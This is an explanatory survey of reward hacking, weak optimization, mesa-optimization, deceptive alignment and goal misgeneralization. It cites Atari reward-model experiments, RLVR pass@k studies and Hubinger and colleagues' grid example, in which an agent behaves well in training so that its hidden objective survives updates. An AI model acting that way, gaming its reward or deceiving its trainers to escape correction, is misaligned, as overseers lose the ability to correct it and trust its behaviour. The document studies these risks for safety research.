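Engineers do not train Bayes-optimal agents, and a GRPO-trained policy has no explicit beliefs about actions it hasn't tried. But like a Bayes-optimal agent, it gets no feedback on those actions, because it learns from its own attempts.

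### Testing the reward model and the policy separately

In a real system it can be hard to tell whether the reward or the policy is at fault. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to separate the two in deep networks. Agents trained on nine Atari games without seeing the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict the annotator's preferences. The policy trained on the reward model's output for 50 million steps, during which the annotator made up to 6,800 comparisons. In some set-ups the agent first learned to imitate a few episodes of expert play.

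In most runs, a program replaced the human annotator and preferred whichever clip had the better true game score. A bad result could then mean either that the reward model had failed to fit the score or that the policy had failed to maximize the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues tested the first cause by plotting the total learned reward against the total true score over stretches of play. The points would fall on a straight line if the reward model were perfect.

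In most games, the reward model trained on the program's preferences was reasonably well aligned. In Enduro, a driving game, models trained on human preferences also did well, and the agents beat the human expert in every condition. In Q\*bert and Hero, human preferences missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, but the models were aligned over 1,000. Human annotators did poorly in Montezuma's Revenge. They penalized dying, which the game's score does not, and learning was very sensitive to labelling errors.

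The policy fell short mainly where exploration was hard. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and in Hero more feedback didn't help. Demonstrations helped a lot in all three games, and even a fifth of them, typically a single episode, significantly improved performance.

The reward models in these failed runs may well have been poor too, so the failures aren't clean examples of a weak policy with a good reward. The reward models that Ibarz and colleagues plotted came from successful runs, so the plots don't show whether the failed agents had a good reward to optimize. Poor exploration can harm the reward model as well as the policy, because the annotator can only compare clips of what the agent did. If the agent never gets anywhere, all the clips look alike, and the reward model learns little about what success looks like.

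Human help with exploration also backfired. Annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, apparently to encourage it. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, much as the marker did in the earlier example.

Ibarz and colleagues then froze reward models from the best runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In no game did this work significantly better than joint training, even though a finished reward model might be expected to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it worked much worse. The new agents found loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their actual score collapsed. The policy optimized its reward effectively, so this is reward hacking rather than weak optimization. During joint training the annotator could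 mark down a loophole once the agent began to use it, and they saw persistent hacking only with frozen models.

Comparing the predicted reward with the true reward distinguishes weak optimization from reward hacking. Under weak optimization both stay low, whereas under reward hacking the predicted reward is high and the true one is low. Atari has a built-in score to compare against, but the tasks for which people want reward models generally don't. In those tasks, the first sign of hacking may be a training curve that looks very good.

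### Training a limited agent on the wrong reward

If a policy can't get good at the correct reward, engineers may get better results by training it on an incorrect one. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this in a second experiment, with a simulated bird that looks for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on it. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's score is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

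The bird learns a model of its world and computes the best plan for that model at every step. But it treats its current observation as the whole state of the world, so it can't remember which corridors it has just checked. Singh and colleagues gave it a reward with two parts, one for eating and one for taking actions it had not recently taken from the same place. They searched for the weights on these two parts that led the bird to eat the most worms, on average, over 200 simulated lifetimes.

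| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When the bird was trained on exactly the reward its designers wanted, it typically ate one worm and got stuck. Its model wrongly predicted food where it had eaten before, so it planned around worms that weren't there. Random movement did far better, because a bird that keeps moving will sometimes land on a worm. The best reward was mostly for novelty. The bird's model was still wrong, but this reward led it to search the corridors systematically.

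Potential shaping adds reward in a way that never changes which policy is best. It could not have helped this bird, which already computes the best plan for its faulty model, because that plan would still be the best one after shaping. Only a reward that changes which plan is best can get the bird moving. More experience wouldn't help either, because the bird lacks the memory that the task requires.

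In the boxes experiment, the agents were limited by a short life. Food sat in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent opened a box and ate on the next step. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one penalized hunger less when a box had just been opened. Agents trained on it "played" with the boxes for the first half of their lives, so they already knew where to go and what to do when food arrived. Agents with a long enough life and a learning method guaranteed to converge would not have needed this reward. Under some other rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

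Such a reward is a deliberate proxy, and it blurs "what" and "how" just as the tailored rewards that Leike and colleagues suggest would. Someone trying to infer the designers' goal from the bird's reward would conclude that they wanted it to wander and cared only a little whether it ate worms. The reward also suits only this bird. A successor that could remember the corridors would do better with the plain reward for eating, and might waste time on novelty if it inherited the old one. Singh and colleagues did not test this, but their framework defines the best reward relative to a particular agent. Engineers using such rewards could no longer switch to a better agent and keep the same reward model.

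This approach still needs the correct reward. To choose between proxies, Singh and colleagues needed the count of worms over many simulated lifetimes for each candidate. If people have to supply that judgment themselves, searching through thousands of proxies is infeasible, and engineers have to guess which one will help.

### Do language models get past what they could already do?

Exploration is now a concern for language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. The reward is close to correct by construction, but the policy learns from its own attempts, and it starts as a base model pretrained on text. Researchers disagree about whether this training can teach a model to reach answers that its base model could not.

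Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 roughly measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

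They also ran training themselves, using GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, with 2,000 mathematics problems for training and 821 held back. The results, in percent, were:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
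| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the range of solvable problems shrank a little. The training reward scores each attempt separately and doesn't reward variety, so by its standard the shortfall in pass@1 is a failure and the shrinkage isn't. A policy that reliably gave the answers the base model finds somewhere in 256 tries would score 67.2 on the training problems. After 450 steps, the trained policy's regret is therefore at least 24.7 points, which shows that optimization was weak even within what the model can already do. Six different algorithms gave similar results.

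With 256 tries, a model might guess a numerical answer, which would inflate its pass@256. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. The pattern was the same for code, which is harder to guess because a program must pass its tests. The base and trained models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a competition exam, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23.

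Their explanation is that the base model's habits limit exploration. There are so many possible texts that a language model could not learn from scratch by trial and error, so it needs those habits to get any reward at all. But they also keep its attempts close to what the base model would write. Attempts that stray far are usually nonsense and earn nothing, so training makes straying even less likely. Consistent with this, sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, though the base model still did better at large k.

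*The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that current training recipes mostly preserved the base model's range of solutions. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that prolonged training, in a method called ProRL, solves some problems that extensive sampling from the base model could not, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both findings can hold at different stages of training. Early training concentrates probability on tokens (word fragments) that the model already favours, which narrows its range. Once those tokens have settled, longer training can shift probability to unlikely but promising ones, which widens the range.

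Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which reinforcement learning improves sub-tasks that the model can already solve sometimes, and the improved sub-tasks combine into solutions that the base model lacked. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about 6 times in a million, and has a 0.15% chance of solving it in 256 tries. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model solves the whole problem about 11% of the time, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. This kind of improvement requires easier problems on which the model sometimes succeeds, and it doesn't help when a necessary step never occurs in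 any attempt.

Cai and colleagues targeted the problems that yield no reward. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find those near the limit of what a model could solve. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to just 20 of these problems before continuing with GRPO. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, in line with Yue and colleagues' results, whereas the guided version ended 9.8 points above the base models. The size of this gain is less certain than it looks, because an AIME exam has only 30 problems and each is worth more than 3 points.

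The gain also isn't evidence that reinforcement learning explores well by itself, because the teacher supplied the missing steps. The Atari agents needed similar help in Montezuma's Revenge, where a single expert episode led to progress that thousands of comparisons had not produced. Neither Yue and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues trained models close in size to the largest commercial ones, whose base versions can presumably already produce a much wider range of solutions.

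## What did the idea of mesa-optimization add?

Weak optimization is visible in the training record because the policy earns much less reward than other policies could. Around 2016, a few AI safety researchers were worrying instead about policies that earn nearly all the available reward. They wanted to know what kind of program training had produced and whether it might have its own objective.

### Optimization daemons

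Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called such programs "optimization daemons". Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, which explains the term, probably appeared in 2016, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*. The Arbital article's central claim is that enough optimization can turn a system into an optimizer in its own right. Its main example is natural selection. Selection for reproduction shaped DNA, and in one lineage it led to brains that could plan. For a long time, pursuing their goals also led these brains to have descendants. Then people began to share what they knew, their abilities grew very fast, and pursuing their goals no longer reliably led to more copies of their DNA.

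The article's worry is about an advanced AI that optimizes its own internal systems and accidentally produces a daemon. It lists four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever optimization takes place:

- The optimization is too weak to produce a daemon.
- The space of possible solutions is too narrow to contain one.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating reasoners outside itself.
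- Any reasoner that the AI does create shares all of its goals and safety properties.

The optimization in systems of the time seemed weak enough to meet the first condition, though nobody knew this for certain.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had a related worry about prediction. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces it to a 2016 blog post on the universal prior, a theoretical scheme that considers every possible program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) explains the worry more simply. If someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and uses it to predict the future, the search may return a reasoner with its own goals, which predicts well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive the search. When conditions change, it may start giving "predictions"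 that serve its goals instead. Its past accuracy is no reassurance, because the search selected for accuracy on past data.

Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), which mostly restates Christiano's comments, gives the example of an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The agent could think about rockets, or it could simulate an alien civilization and ask it for a design. The aliens might have good reason to supply a design that gets the rocket to Neptune but also subtly serves their own ends.

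### How good is the analogy with evolution?

The computer engineer Wei Dai had compared AI with human evolution in a mailing list message on the last day of 2003, which he reproduces in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. He asked why people are not "faithful servants of our genes", and pointed to birth control and societies whose birth rates had fallen below replacement. He expected a superintelligence to get around built-in desires and constraints just as easily. The message went mostly unnoticed, and Dai thinks MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

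One of the analogy's several weak points is that evolution does not train a brain the way engineers train a network. An animal learns throughout its life, but what it learned is lost when it dies, and selection then slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the network's parameters directly, so training has no equivalent of this loss at death. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) uses this difference to argue against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did.

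Fitness is also a changing objective, because the traits that help an animal reproduce depend on its surroundings and on other animals. In much of machine learning, the objective stays the same throughout training. This difference matters less for reinforcement learning with several agents, where each agent's best policy depends on what the others have learned.

As a third objection, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence was an enormous success as measured by copied genes. It adds that if intelligent species commonly stopped serving their genes, the historical record should contain ruined cities built by other intelligent animals that died out. This answers the claim that such a mismatch ends in catastrophe, but not the more modest claim that optimizing for one thing can produce an agent that pursues another. Most people who want children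 do not want them as a means of spreading their genes, and few of those who understand genetic fitness try to maximize it.

Human evolution is one real case of an optimization process producing an optimizer with a different objective, but we can learn little from it about how often this happens or how badly it turns out. Hubinger and colleagues use the analogy as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warn that it would not survive intense scrutiny.

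### A definition based on search

Hubinger and colleagues thought that the term "daemon" made the learned program sound like a person. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Because this definition concerns the system's internal structure, behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

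Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible network parameters for ones that earn more reward. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and the training reward the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective it searches with its mesa-objective. (They use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".) The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

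In the corridor from earlier, one network might contain only the rule "go right". Another might simulate several routes, check which one ends in cell 4, and take it. Both go right and collect the coin, but only the second has a mesa-objective. If a wall now blocks the corridor and a side passage leads around it, the first network walks into the wall, while the second finds the passage. The second still navigates well, but it heads for cell 4 even if the coin is elsewhere.

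Hubinger and colleagues call what a system appears to pursue its behavioural objective, a concept they credit to Leike and colleagues' 2018 agenda. It is the reward *r′* in the definition of the reward–result gap. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though it might be no more informative than "1 for behaving like a bottle cap, 0 otherwise". Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to have a more meaningful one, because the mesa-objective determines what the system does after training. A gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective then causes a gap between the base objective and the behavioural objective.

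The 2018 definition specified only that *r* and *r′* differ. Hubinger and colleagues proposed a possible cause inside the network that researchers could look for and perhaps predict. They also named the two conditions that can fail. Outer alignment means the base objective matches what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means the mesa-objective matches the base objective.

Why training might not deliver inner alignment is clearest in symbols. Let θ be the network's parameters, m(θ) the mesa-objective those parameters encode, and V the expected return, as in the definition of regret. If the network plans perfectly for its own objective, then

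θ\* = the θ that maximizes V(π(θ); r, D), where π(θ) = the policy that maximizes V(π; m(θ), D)

The reward r appears only in the first expression, where it scores the policy's results on the training situations D. Nothing compares m(θ) with r directly, so any mesa-objective that leads to the same actions in training gets the same score.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, asked whether a behavioural definition would be easier to work with, since gradient descent selects mainly on behaviour and researchers know little about what goes on inside networks. Hubinger agreed that training focuses on behaviour, but said this is why looking at behaviour isn't enough. A network trained on small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the end might learn to head for the end or for the arrow, and as with the coin-seeker and the right-goer, its behaviour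 in training would be the same either way. Which goal it learns depends on the inductive bias of training. Hubinger argued that reasoning about inductive bias requires knowing what the candidates look like inside, for example which is simpler.

This is a good argument for caring about a network's internals, but a weaker one for making search the dividing line, since a network could follow the green arrow using simple rules instead of search.

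### When would training produce a search?

Search is not always worth learning. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off when tasks are so varied that ready-made rules can't cover them, and they use a toy model to show why. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training can apply P bits in total, and the environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. If it costs training f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of search whenever it acts, the optimization that reaches each situation is

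(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

The rest of the training budget has to be spread over all N situations, but the network can apply its whole search to the situation it is in. For example, let P be 1,000 and let each bit of search use up 20 bits of training. With 10 situations, a network that doesn't search gets 100 bits in each, while one with 10 bits of search gets 90. With 1,000 situations, the network without search gets 1 bit in each and the one with search gets 10.8. In general, adding a bit of search helps if it uses up fewer than N bits of training.

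The result depends on the assumption that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. Real situations overlap, and rules that carry over from one to the next would weaken the case for search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model includes many questionable simplifications.

The other main argument is that search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A program that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. A training process biased towards simple solutions might therefore find the general solver even if the policy was trained on only one maze. Tasks that involve predicting people could also favour search, because people plan, and the machinery for modelling their planning can be reused to plan.

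Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce search. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and an incomplete search algorithm may be useless, so there may be no series of small improvements that leads to a complete one. Engineers can build the search in by hand, as they did for the strongest chess and Go programs of the time, which leaves less need for the network to learn it. A penalty on running time should favour rules worked out during training over search at run time.

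Christiano's post considers an extreme version of that last idea, asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon. He suspects not. If a daemon spends effort working out whether it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that step and just predict well. This is hard to prove because the daemon's reasoning might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could extract the useful part. Christiano doesn't think the answer would matter much in itself, since nearly all realistic training methods favour simplicity as well as speed.

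### How can the wrong objective look right?

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training reward on past training data but not across the situations it may meet later. They distinguish three ways this can happen and illustrate two of them with cleaning robots.

In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective is something that was correlated with the reward in training. Suppose two robots are trained to clean floors. One maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, which cleans the floor as a side effect until the robot finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep it again. The other maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner, so it cleans the floor to collect dust until it finds an easier source, such as a potted plant full of soil.

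In approximate alignment, the network has learned nearly the right objective but can't represent it exactly. For instance, a small network might store a rough version of a cleaning standard with hundreds of rules. It would do well on ordinary rooms but make mistakes in cases that only the full standard covers.

In suboptimality alignment, a system behaves well because of a mistake or limitation in its own reasoning, so giving it more knowledge or more time to think can make its behaviour worse. Suppose a robot's objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and it believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It cleans diligently until it learns that the dirt still exists, which can happen without any change in its surroundings. A system may also know only one simple strategy at first, which happens to be harmless, and find a more complicated and harmful one after running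 for longer.

The training data may not determine which objective is correct, for the same reason that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe a further difficulty that remains even when the data do determine it. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the lamp being on. An observer could work out from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp. But a network that pursues button presses and one that pursues lamplight both press the button as often as they can. Training scores only the presses, so it doesn't favour the network that pursues lamplight.

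### Deceptive alignment

Enough varied training might force a network to represent the base objective in full. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the network might still not be aligned, because it could learn the base objective as a fact about its situation while continuing to pursue a different objective. In deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimizer performs well in training because it expects this to serve its own objective later.

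"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid. The reward is for reaching corner A, but the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes, followed by three without updates. If the agent goes to B during training, the update permanently changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three. An agent that knows all this will go to A during training. Its regret on the training reward is zero, the same as that of an agent whose objective is to reach A.

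Three things have to be true for this to work:

- *The mesa-objective extends across parameter updates.* An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to give up B now in exchange for B later.
- *The agent has some model of what training selects for.* Otherwise it doesn't know that going to B has a price.
- *The agent expects the threat of modification to end.* If it expects training to continue forever and sees no way to escape it, cooperating gains it nothing.

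Hubinger and colleagues are unsure when training would favour objectives that extend across updates, though they suggest it might on tasks that require planning across episodes. They think the second condition is easier to meet. A system that forecasts technology stocks, for example, might read about current AI methods and recognize its own situation. The analogy with evolution is misleading here, because a language model can read about reinforcement learning, while early humans could not learn about DNA. The third condition can be met even if the agent's expectation is wrong.

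Once a system is fully deceptive, its objective has little effect on what it does in training, so training is unlikely to change it much. Hubinger and colleagues describe the objective as "crystallizing". They also describe a race earlier in training, while a misaligned system is still learning what training rewards. If updates correct its objective before it works out the base objective, it ends up aligned. Otherwise, it may end up deceptive.

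Several features of training affect whether a policy learns to search and what it searches for, and not all of their effects are reassuring. The table lists the effects Hubinger and colleagues expect.

| Feature of training | Learned search | Which objective |
|---|---|---|
| More varied tasks | More likely | More proxies available, and each saves more computation |
| Preference for simple solutions | More likely | Favours simple proxies, and may favour deception |
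| Penalty on running time | Less likely | Favours proxies, but makes deception costlier |
| Larger network | More likely | Less approximation error; effect on deception unclear |
| Search built in by hand | Less need to learn it | Engineers can train the objective directly, but new situations may still expose errors |

Hubinger and colleagues call this analysis speculative, and their 2019 paper contains no experiments. It gives a coherent account of how deceptive alignment could arise, but does not estimate how likely that is.

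### Must a model with a different objective score worse?

One objection is that a model that isn't optimizing its reward should get less reward than one that is, so training should correct it. If it doesn't, training either stopped too early or lacked the right data, and these are familiar machine learning problems that need no special theory.

Hubinger replies that a deceptively aligned model need not score worse. This is logically possible, as the grid example shows. A model can also match the best score without deception, as the right-goer did in the corridor. But deceptive alignment depends on the three conditions above, and his reply gives no reason to think they hold for a particular model.

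He also argues that training may settle on a proxy even if it earns somewhat less reward, because the proxy is simpler, faster to compute or easier for training to find. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to human pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later, which takes much more computation than disliking pain.

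In a network with limited time to compute, such a proxy can even score higher than the true objective. Suppose one network pursues the true objective, spends half its time working out what the reward requires, plans with the rest, and succeeds on 80% of training tasks. Another pursues a proxy that agrees with the reward on 95% of tasks. It can spend all its time planning, so it succeeds on 90% of those tasks and none of the others, which gives 85.5% overall. Training will therefore favor the proxy. With unlimited time, both networks would plan perfectly, and the first would score 100% while the second scored 95%. The objection is right that the proxy falls short of the best conceivable policy, but a network of this size may be unable to reach that policy.

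The objection is stronger when training can reach a faithful network and the proxy loses a lot of reward. Each failure then counts against the proxy, and more training should shift the network away from it. When the proxy and the reward rarely disagree, training can leave the proxy in place, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof allows. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much reward a proxy loses in training, which the 2019 paper doesn't estimate.

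Some object that these problems are familiar. Hubinger and colleagues agree that inner misalignment is a kind of robustness failure, but argue that such failures differ in their consequences. A network that breaks down in a new situation is usually less dangerous than one that keeps planning competently for the wrong goal. Hubinger told Filan that continuous retraining doesn't remove the difficulty, because the system must act on each new input before the next update can correct it. This delay is tolerable when people can undo the system's mistakes, but dangerous otherwise.

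### Do trained networks search?

The least secure part of the framework is its premise that training can produce a network that is itself an optimizer. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected this mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They acknowledged it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, because nobody had a precise general definition of "optimizer" and tools for looking inside networks were limited. Their closest examples were networks that learned to adapt to new tasks without further training, which their builders took as a sign that a learning procedure was running inside the network.

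There is now more direct evidence of planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the hand-built search that normally accompanies it. In positions that call for a sequence of precise moves, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with that information made the network choose worse current moves.

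Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one bad push can make a level impossible. The agent had memory but no built-in planner. The researchers found internal representations of where it was going to push the boxes, and changing these representations changed what it did. The agent also benefited from extra time to compute before moving, and its method resembled a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This fits the 2019 argument fairly well, because Hubinger and colleagues thought that varied puzzles and memory would favour search.

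Language models also plan to some extent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how one of its models writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model activated candidate words for the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed one candidate, the model wrote a line that led to a different ending.

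These results make it hard to maintain that training yields only collections of reflexes. But planning alone doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicit objective that the network uses to compare options. None of the three studies isolates such an objective that could be checked against the training reward. The rhyming model might choose its candidates by association. The Sokoban agent comes closest to the definition, but its plans serve the task it was trained on, so it is at most a mesa-optimizer, not a misaligned one.

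Language models that write out long chains of reasoning often propose an approach, find a flaw in it and try another, which looks like search in text. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that search would be easier to learn for a model that can save and recall intermediate results, which written reasoning makes possible. But these models rarely write down, as an objective, the standard they use to choose between approaches, and that standard may vary from task to task.

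Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. The CoinRun agent heads competently for the right-hand end of the level, and may well do so without any search.

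## What is goal misgeneralization, and what did its experiments find?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a policy trained on correct feedback stays competent after its surroundings change but pursues an unintended goal. The definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the network, so it covers the CoinRun agent, which gets skilfully to the wrong place but may not search for anything.

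### From robustness to goals

The idea grew out of work on mesa-optimization. Mikulik helped write "Risks from Learned Optimization", and "2-D Robustness" set out a framing that hadn't fit naturally in that paper. Mikulik separated capabilities from objectives because two different failures can cause the same drop in a system's score. The system may break down and do nothing useful, or it may competently achieve an objective that its designers didn't train it on.

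If that is right, more robust capabilities help only when the objective also carries over to new situations. Mikulik suggested that people might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation. A confused system is unlikely to resist being shut down, but one whose skills still work there might.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether anyone can distinguish failures of capability from failures of the objective. One described a classifier mislabeling a picture of a panda as a pure failure of capability. Another replied that if the objective is "classify pandas accurately", the objective has failed as well. A cleaner example was a robot that plans its movements by search, using a reward that its designers wrote by hand. On unfamiliar tasks it often scores badly by that reward because the search is too weak. The robot's objective is written in its program, but a trained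 network's is not, so the distinction is harder to draw for a network. The commenter who gave the robot example thought it worth drawing anyway, because capability failures may well disappear as systems grow, while failures of the objective may get worse.

Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey then used the phrase "objective robustness" in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for what they described as the first explicit demonstrations of the problem in trained agents. The fuller 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues changed the name to "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed, to avoid confusion with mistakes in the reward. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, but an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on its training reward once the situation changes.

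Langosco and colleagues also give "reward–result gap" as an earlier term for the mismatch they study, between what training optimized and what the model seems to optimize. The earlier term also covers a policy that performs badly because its training stalled, whereas goal misgeneralization requires both a competent policy and a change of situation.

### Three definitions

Langosco and colleagues turned "acts competently towards some goal" into a calculation, using a test that Laurent Orseau and two co-authors had developed in 2018. The test compares two explanations of a run, meaning the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces. Either the policy is an agent, which acts so as to obtain some reward, or it is a device, which follows a fixed rule from observations to actions. For a run τ,

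P(τ | agent) = sum over rewards R of P(τ | R) × prior(R)

P(τ | device) = sum over rules d of P(τ | d) × prior(d)

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward after the shift and its runs are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which reward the policy most plausibly pursues.

The researchers ran the test in a 20-by-20 grid. There was one possible reward for reaching each accessible square and another for reaching the true goal wherever it was. The calculation weighted these rewards equally and allowed for some random moves. A device's only input was the type of square in front of it. They then scripted four kinds of run. In the table, a lower negative log-probability means a better explanation.

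| Scripted run | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place, though the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless they happen on one memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

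The calculation distinguishes a run in which the agent goes expertly to the wrong square from one in which it gets lost. But the researchers wrote these runs to fit the categories, so the table shows only that the formula sorts clear-cut cases correctly, not whether it would sort trained networks correctly. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments.

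The test's result also depends on how well simple rules work in the environment. In the corridor, an observer who gives equal weight to four possible destinations assigns a probability of 1/4 to the right-goer's run to cell 4. An observer who gives equal weight to the rules "always left" and "always right" assigns it 1/2, so the test would classify the right-goer as a device. The test needs mazes, where a fixed rule soon gets stuck.

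Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning and does not assume that the systems perform search internally. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if it can be made to do the task well there with little tuning, such as a better prompt or some further training, relative to learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. This use of "goal" does not imply that the model desires anything or that the network represents the goal.

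The capability condition changes how some failures are classified. Suppose a CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level because its network can't tell a coin from the background. Under the agents-and-devices definition, this is goal misgeneralization, since the agent acts purposefully and scores badly. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because the agent could not have pursued the coin. One could test whether an agent has the capability by training it briefly on levels with moved coins and seeing whether it learns much faster than a fresh network. Shah and colleagues chose their own examples by a looser standard, requiring that the model visibly keep some clear capabilities.

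Shah and colleagues also disagree with Langosco and colleagues about which systems the concept applies to. In reinforcement learning, capabilities are roughly an understanding of how the environment responds, and goals are roughly what the agent tries to bring about. Langosco and colleagues think the two are hard to separate in an ordinary classifier. Shah and colleagues do apply the term to classifiers, for example to one that learned to call skin lesions malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. That classifier could be described as pursuing the goal "detect rulers", but the description adds little to the older term, spurious correlation. Goal misgeneralization is a more useful term for an agent that must take many well-chosen steps to reach its goal.

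*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives a stricter definition. It describes an environment as a diagram of causes and effects, and a distribution shift as an intervention that changes how some variables behave. Training has "goal-environment ambiguity" between two objectives if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is optimal for the training objective in training, but in new situations is optimal for another objective and does very badly on the original one. The paper proves that if training is ambiguous in this way, and the other objective diverges enough outside training, a method that could return any agent optimal in training may return one that misgeneralizes.

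The proof follows almost directly from the definitions and, like the proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, shows only what may happen. The definition requires exact optimality, so it excludes any proxy that loses even a little reward in training, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for a margin.

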